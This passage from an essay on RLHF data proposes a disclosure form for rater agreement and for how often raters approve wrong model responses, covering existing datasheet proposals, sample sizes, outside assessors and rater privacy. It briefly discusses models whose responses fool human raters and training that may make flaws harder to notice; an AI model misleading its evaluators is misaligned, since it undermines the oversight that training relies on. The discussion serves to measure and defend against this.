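A developer can estimate the agreement rate by having two raters judge each comparison in a random sample. If raters agree about 73 percent of the time, 840 comparisons are enough to estimate the rate to within 3 points at 95 percent confidence. That is less than 1 percent of a dataset of 100,000 comparisons. Even at ten minutes per comparison, the time WebGPT's raters needed, the extra judgments would take about 140 hours. InstructGPT's published rate also came from the minority of comparisons that had more than one rater.

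The objection is stronger for feedback from users. Privacy makes it hard for a company to show a user's conversation to a second person, who might not know what the user wanted anyway. A developer could fairly say that it has no meaningful agreement rate to publish for this kind of data.

Companies also rely less on human judgments when another language model compares the responses or a program checks them. Two runs of the same program on the same code will normally agree, so readers would learn very little from their agreement rate. This is a good reason for agreement rates to become less prominent, but it can't fully explain why Anthropic doesn't publish them, since it still pays people to choose between responses.

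Information about human raters still matters when an AI judge replaces them, because developers often check the judge by comparing its choices with people's. If most of those people missed the same false claim, a judge that missed it too would look accurate.

Automatic checks can also approve wrong answers. A developer who tests the median program only on an already sorted list will reward the broken version every time. The equivalent disclosure for such a check would be its false approval rate, measured with a more thorough set of tests.

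### What outside assessors could see

Some outsiders now have access that could let them examine ratings that developers haven't published. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. In November, OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

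METR's work at Anthropic has so far included a different kind of question, which is how much AI speeds up the company's AI research. Mowshowitz gives METR's estimate as a factor of about 1.9, and notes that METR was able to test an early version of a model that was stronger at such research than the one Anthropic released. Access to unreleased models doesn't necessarily include access to training data, and a vendor may hold the records of individual ratings instead of the AI company.

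If the scope includes those records, an assessor could learn things that can't be learned from a published kappa. They could compare agreement before and after filtering, and see which raters the vendor removed and whether it removed them for careless work or for disagreeing with the others. They could also read the instructions to see whether a rater who preferred a false but helpful response had made a mistake or done as asked.

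The raw ratings still wouldn't show how often raters were fooled. To find that out, the assessor would need to have someone with more time, better tools or specialist knowledge check a sample of the responses that raters had approved. Under either agreement, the result might not be published in full. OpenAI might consider the false approval rate confidential, although an overall figure would be easier to release than the examples behind it.

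## What could a standard disclosure contain?

Five existing proposals cover most of what a reader needs to interpret an agreement rate, but none specifically covers how often raters approved wrong responses. A standard form could have one part on agreement and another on whether raters were fooled. Developers could complete much of the first part from records they already keep. The second part would require new measurements on responses with reference answers, and the number of responses needed would depend on how small a change the developer wanted to detect.

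### What existing proposals ask about raters

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) takes its idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. Its questions cover who collected the data and how much they were paid, whether the data contain errors or noise, whether the creators removed any examples, and whether they kept the raw data. None of the questions is about agreement between raters, but answers to those about removed examples and raw data would help readers interpret NVIDIA's filtered kappas.

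The researchers tested their questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers moved those questions to the relevant stages of the work. Developers might likewise avoid a separate section on whether raters were fooled, so the form should require them to write "not measured" rather than leave an answer blank.

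*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) is a similar set of questions for datasets that crowdworkers label. The questions cover the exact instructions, the choice of raters, pay, any analysis of disagreement, and how individual answers relate to the final labels. Developers answer in prose, so they could describe their analysis of disagreement without giving a rate. In the paper's hypothetical project, raters judge whether 20,000 tweets are toxic. The project's researchers expect some raters to rush, and assume that the rushed answers are randomly distributed. This is risky because people in a hurry may all use the same shortcut, such as looking for swear words, and make the same mistakes.

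The most detailed questions about agreement are in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021), a form for experiments in which people judge the output of language systems. Researchers use it to report how many raters took part, what training and time limits those raters had, and which raters or judgments were excluded. They also report the method and result of any agreement measurement, both between raters and between one rater's repeated judgments.

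Another question on the form is whether the researchers tested raters with outputs they knew to be good or bad. A developer who runs such tests already has the counts needed to calculate a false approval rate on those outputs, but no question on the form specifically covers that rate. If the developer removes raters who fail, the rate still has to include their answers, or it will look lower than it was.

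*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024), the third version of the form, recommends completing it before the experiment begins. This would prevent a developer from trying several tie rules and publishing the one that gives the highest agreement. It also recommends that every evaluation include a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample must be to detect an effect of a given size.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) proposes disclosures specifically for RLHF that could reveal risks in a model. Developers would report how they selected and trained raters, how they chose the examples to be judged, what kind of feedback raters gave, and how they checked quality and consistency between raters. They would also report how the reward model treats disagreement, for example as noise. The proposal includes tests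 of whether the finished model can deceive a human, which is close to the question of whether raters were fooled, but these tests would not measure how often the model's ordinary mistakes get past the raters who train it.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend the newest list, based on their audit of academic papers. They want every paper to report, for each annotation task, at least recruitment, the number of raters and items, raters per item, training, language proficiency, expertise, pay, quality control and access to the guidelines. They leave agreement rates out of this minimum because some tasks have only one rater per item, but they expect papers to report one wherever it applies.

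### Part one: agreement

The form below draws on these proposals and on the problems with published agreement rates. It is not an existing standard. The right-hand column fills in the first part for InstructGPT, using what Ouyang and colleagues published.

| What to report | InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Which groups the rate compares | Training raters with each other; held-out raters with each other |
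| Source and size of each rater pool | Upwork and Scale AI; about 40 contractors in the main group. BLANK: size of the held-out group |
| Screening and training | Screening test for training raters only; introductory training, with a chat room for questions |
| Instructions | Published for the final evaluations. BLANK: full instructions for the training data |
| Answer format and tie rule | Rankings of four to nine responses, with ties allowed. BLANK: how ties counted toward agreement |
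| Time allowed for each judgment | BLANK |
| Raters per comparison | One for most comparisons. BLANK: how many had more, and how the researchers chose them |
| Agreement before filtering | 72.6% and 77.3%, if these are unfiltered. BLANK: whether they are |
| Agreement after filtering | BLANK |
| Share of data skipped or removed | Raters skipped very unclear prompts, and researchers dropped ties. BLANK: how many of each |
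| Margin of error and number of comparisons | ±1.5 and ±1.3 points at 95% confidence. BLANK: number of comparisons |
| Agreement for each type of task | BLANK |
| Raters' agreement with their own earlier judgments | BLANK |

The number of comparisons behind the 72.6 percent is one of the more important blanks because it affects how precise the figure is. If the researchers used the standard formula for a percentage, a margin of 1.5 points implies about 3,400 comparisons. If raters ranked nine responses each time, those comparisons could come from fewer than 100 prompts.

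Ouyang and colleagues point out that comparisons from the same ranking are strongly related. A rater who misreads a prompt may get many of the comparisons for that prompt wrong. If the correlation between agreement on any two comparisons from a nine-response ranking were only 0.1, the true margin would be about 3 points instead of 1.5. Ouyang and colleagues don't specify whether the published margin allows for this. A developer completing the form should therefore give the number of prompts as well as the number of comparisons.

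It also matters how the researchers chose the comparisons that got a second rater. If they mostly checked new raters' early work, the agreement rate would describe beginners. If they mostly sought a second opinion on hard cases, it would understate agreement on the rest. A random sample avoids both problems.

A disclosure could include how many prompts raters skipped, because skipping could make agreement look higher. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and generally to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for. Both instructions are sensible, but they remove cases where two people would probably have disagreed. A reader can't estimate the effect without knowing the number of skipped prompts.

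A standard disclosure could usefully include how often raters agree with their own earlier judgments, which helps separate carelessness from stable differences in taste. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers need to establish whether ratings are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. If two raters agree with each other 70 percent of the time but with themselves 95 percent of the time, most of their disagreement is stable. If they agree with themselves only 72 percent of the time, it is too early to discuss whose values the model should follow.

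OpenAI could probably have filled most of the blanks from its own records if there had been a standard list.

If an AI model does the judging, the form needs different details, because a published agreement rate between the judge and human raters means little without them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest reporting the exact model and version, its instructions and its settings. The answer format can matter too. Jha had a model judge 500 comparisons twice with the same instructions, changing only whether it gave its score inside a short block of structured text or by itself. The two sets of answers matched 47.2 percent of the time. Three AI judges also reversed their preference in 24 to 45 percent of comparisons when Jha swapped the order of the responses.

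### Part two: fooling

The second part requires a sample of responses with reference answers, which ordinary raters judge without seeing those answers.

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| How the developer chose the sample, and which tasks it covers | A sample of arithmetic problems reveals little about medical advice |
| How it obtained the reference answers | Software tests, experts without a time limit and planted errors have different weaknesses |
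| Estimated error rate of the reference answers | Errors here can look like errors by raters |
| Raters, instructions and time limits | These should match ordinary rating, or the result won't apply to it |
| Rater accuracy | It includes mistakes in both directions |
| False approval rate, with the number of wrong responses | This is the main measure of missed flaws |
| Share of correct responses that raters rejected | Raters who reject everything have a false approval rate of zero |
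| Share of wrong responses that most raters approved | This reveals shared errors |
| All of these rates before and after training | A rise suggests that training made flaws harder to notice |
| Share of raters who changed their verdict after seeing the flaw | Some raters may have noticed it and not minded |

In preference data, the equivalent of a false approval is choosing an incorrect response over a correct one. This choice is harder to interpret than a verdict of correct or incorrect, because a rater may knowingly prefer a false but helpful answer, as InstructGPT's training instructions allowed. Asking raters separately whether each response is correct removes most of this ambiguity.

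The comparison before and after training should use the same questions where possible, in random order, and raters shouldn't know which version of the model wrote each response. Otherwise, a change in question difficulty or raters' expectations could look like a change in how misleading the responses are.

### How many wrong responses are enough?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the false approval rate rose from *f*₁ before training to *f*₂ afterward. The usual standard is 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. This means that the test would report a change 5 percent of the time if there were none, and would detect a real change of the stated size 80 percent of the time. The number of wrong responses needed from each version of the model is approximately

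*n* = 7.85 × [*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)] / (*f*₂ − *f*₁)²

where 7.85 follows from the chosen significance and power. The formula assumes one verdict per response and separate samples for the two versions. Only wrong responses count, so the developer has to check many more responses to find enough of them.

| Rise in false approval rate | Wrong responses needed per model | Responses to check if 20% are wrong | Responses to check if 5% are wrong |
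|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 35% | About 1,370 | 6,850 | 27,400 |
| 30% to 40% | About 350 | 1,750 | 7,000 |
| 30% to 50% | About 90 | 450 | 1,800 |

Wen and colleagues had roughly 100 questions per setup, which was enough to detect the increases of 18 to 24 points that they found. A sample of that size would usually miss an increase of 5 points. A developer could reasonably start with 90 wrong responses per model, but finding no significant rise would be weak evidence that nothing had changed. With 90 responses, a false approval rate of 30 percent has a margin of error of more than 9 points.

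Having more people judge each response adds less information when their verdicts are correlated. If the correlation between raters' verdicts on wrong responses is 0.5, three raters provide as much information as one and a half independent ones. With three raters per response instead of one, the developer would need about 910 wrong responses rather than 1,370 to detect the smallest rise in the table, but would pay for twice as many judgments. The extra raters are still useful for finding responses that fool nearly everyone.

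The reference answers are likely to cost more than the raters' verdicts. At ten minutes each, 1,370 verdicts would take about 230 hours. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that preparing reference answers for 72 annotation tasks took about €6,300 of staff time, or €88 per task. At that rate, checking 450 responses would cost about €40,000 and checking 6,850 would cost about €600,000. These figures are only rough guides because annotation tasks differ from the responses being checked here. The cost also depends on the type of response, since an expert may need hours to check a legal argument, while running a program through existing tests costs almost nothing.

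Liu and colleagues make a stronger version of the objection about cost. They calculate that, on three of the four datasets they studied, an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 judgments to find out whether one rater is working carefully. For a rater who makes 1,000 judgments a week, a weekly check would be impractical. They add that a company with enough experts to do this could have them rate the responses instead, and would then need a way to assess the experts.

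This is a good argument against having experts monitor every rater, but a published disclosure needs only an average for the whole pool. One sample of a few hundred responses can provide that average, regardless of the number of raters.

A long form also takes time to fill in. Shimorina and Belz (2022) call this overhead "substantial" in their account of researchers' early experience with the Human Evaluation Datasheet. Belz and Thomson agree that the first form is hard work but report that later ones take much less time. A company that collects preference data continuously could have software fill in most of part one, since the number of raters, the tie rule and the agreement rate don't need written explanations.

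### Tasks without a right answer

Many requests people make to chatbots have no reference answer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes tasks with known answers as an established way to check raters, but notes that preference data often have no correct labels.

Shimorina and Belz's form separates "correctness", where it's possible to specify in general when an output is fully right, from "goodness", where people can only judge which of two outputs is better. Part two should cover only correctness. A single response can involve both. In a biography of a minor composer, for example, liveliness is a matter of goodness, while the composer's birth date and the existence of the operas it mentions are matters of correctness that someone can look up.

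The developer should also report what share of its data such checks could cover. If only a fifth of the responses contain claims that someone can check, a low false approval rate applies only to that fifth. The rate could be higher for other factual claims, because errors that are easy for an expert to check may also be easier for raters to notice.

Reference answers can be wrong, and these errors distort the measured false approval rate more as models improve. Suppose raters approve 30 percent of wrong responses and 90 percent of correct ones, both before and after training. The reference process marks every wrong response as wrong, but also marks 2 percent of correct responses as wrong. If 40 percent of the model's responses are wrong before training, the measured false approval rate is 32 percent, close to the true 30 percent. If only 5 percent are wrong after training, more than a quarter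 of the responses marked wrong are actually correct, and the measured rate is 47 percent. The developer would report an increase even though raters were no more likely to approve a wrong response.

A second, independent check of the responses marked wrong would remove most of these errors. This takes much less work than rechecking the whole sample, because few of a good model's responses are marked wrong. It wouldn't find wrong responses that the reference process missed, so the developer should also recheck a random sample of the other responses.

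An expert's judgment isn't automatically a reference answer. Jha compared the judgments of MT-Bench's creators with those of recruited experts on the benchmark's chatbot responses. In 246 comparisons where both groups were unanimous, they chose opposite winners 8.5 percent of the time. Some of these disagreements may have been matters of taste. For a factual question, the form should record the experts' qualifications and what they did to find the answer, such as running the code or reading the cited source.

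### If agreement becomes a target

Publishing agreement rates could encourage developers to raise them in ways that make the data worse. The easiest way is to stop hiring people who disagree. BeaverTails rejected batches of work that fell below 90 percent agreement with its researchers, even without outside pressure. A company could also choose comparisons with more obvious answers, or write instructions that settle close calls by an arbitrary rule.

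High agreement isn't always desirable in the first place. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can have:

- Under "extension", they apply the developer's own standards to cases that the developer has no time to judge.
- Under "evidence", they help establish a fact, which may be whether a statement is true or what a community finds offensive.
- Under "authority", they help decide how the model should behave because they represent the wider population.

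Coyne argues that agreement is a suitable check when raters extend the developer's judgment or provide evidence about an ordinary fact, because there is a standard for them to converge on, but not when they represent a population. If 60 percent of the public want a chatbot to discuss a topic frankly and 40 percent don't, two raters chosen at random from that public should agree only 52 percent of the time. Training them to agree 90 percent of the time would destroy the information the developer was trying to collect.

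This is persuasive, although agreement is weaker evidence than Coyne suggests, even for facts, because raters can agree on a wrong answer. Coyne recommends splitting a rating task into separate questions and treating each according to the raters' role in it. The disclosure form could do the same, since an overall agreement rate would hide differences between the questions. For ratings of replies to customers, a developer might report how often raters agreed with its researchers on company policy, how accurate they were on facts when checked against reference answers, and the full distribution of their opinions on tone.

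Part two also gives developers less reason to manipulate the agreement rate. Dropping the raters who noticed an error would raise agreement, but it would also raise the false approval rate. A developer could still make the false approval rate look better by testing raters on obvious errors or giving them an hour for judgments that normally take three minutes. The form therefore includes how the developer chose the errors and what conditions the raters worked under, and readers should distrust a rate reported without those details.

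### Protecting raters

Publishing individual ratings would let other researchers recalculate agreement under different rules, though detailed records can expose the raters. Jha couldn't use HelpSteer2 to compare rater pools because its public release had combined scores and no rater identities. Jha recommends keeping each person's labels.

Raters are easiest to identify in small groups. Nineteen of InstructGPT's raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey, and several nationalities seem to have had only one respondent. If OpenAI had released every rater's choices alongside their nationality, a coworker might have recognized someone and learned how they judged political or sexual content. *CrowdWorkSheets* warns developers who publish demographic information to take extra care that nobody can identify the raters. Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that reporting standards shouldn't pressure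 researchers to collect sensitive information they don't need.

Most of the form doesn't need personal information. To report agreement, accuracy and false approval, a developer can identify each rater by a random code and keep the codes separate from names and demographics. Where raters' backgrounds matter, as in judgments of hate speech, the developer can publish results for large groups and combine the small ones. Even with codes, a vendor that kept the original records could match them to its staff and penalize people who often disagreed. The developer's contract with the vendor could forbid this.

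### A public form and a private report

Some details behind the form are better suited to a private report for an outside assessor. These include trade secrets and examples of wrong responses that fooled raters. If a developer published the examples, future models might train on them, and the test would stop working. People could also use the examples to mislead others.

Casper and colleagues argue that companies can often describe their safety measures without revealing how to build the model, and that when they can't, they can disclose the details privately to auditors. Auditors could also confirm that the sample was random and have someone recheck the reference answers, which readers of a public form can't do.

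A private report does little for anyone else, though. A hospital choosing between two chatbots couldn't compare their false approval rates, and researchers couldn't find out whether these rates tend to rise as models improve. Casper and colleagues similarly argue for transparency, which they expect to help outsiders hold companies accountable and track progress on the problems of RLHF. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI depend on those companies for access, and the companies can redact parts of the assessors' writing.

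The stronger arrangement is to publish the completed form and give the assessor the records behind it. The public version would contain only rates, counts and methods. The assessor would check that the numbers match the records and that the developer hadn't left out an unfavorable test. If the developer considered its false approval rate confidential, the public form should at least record that someone measured it and that the developer withheld the result.
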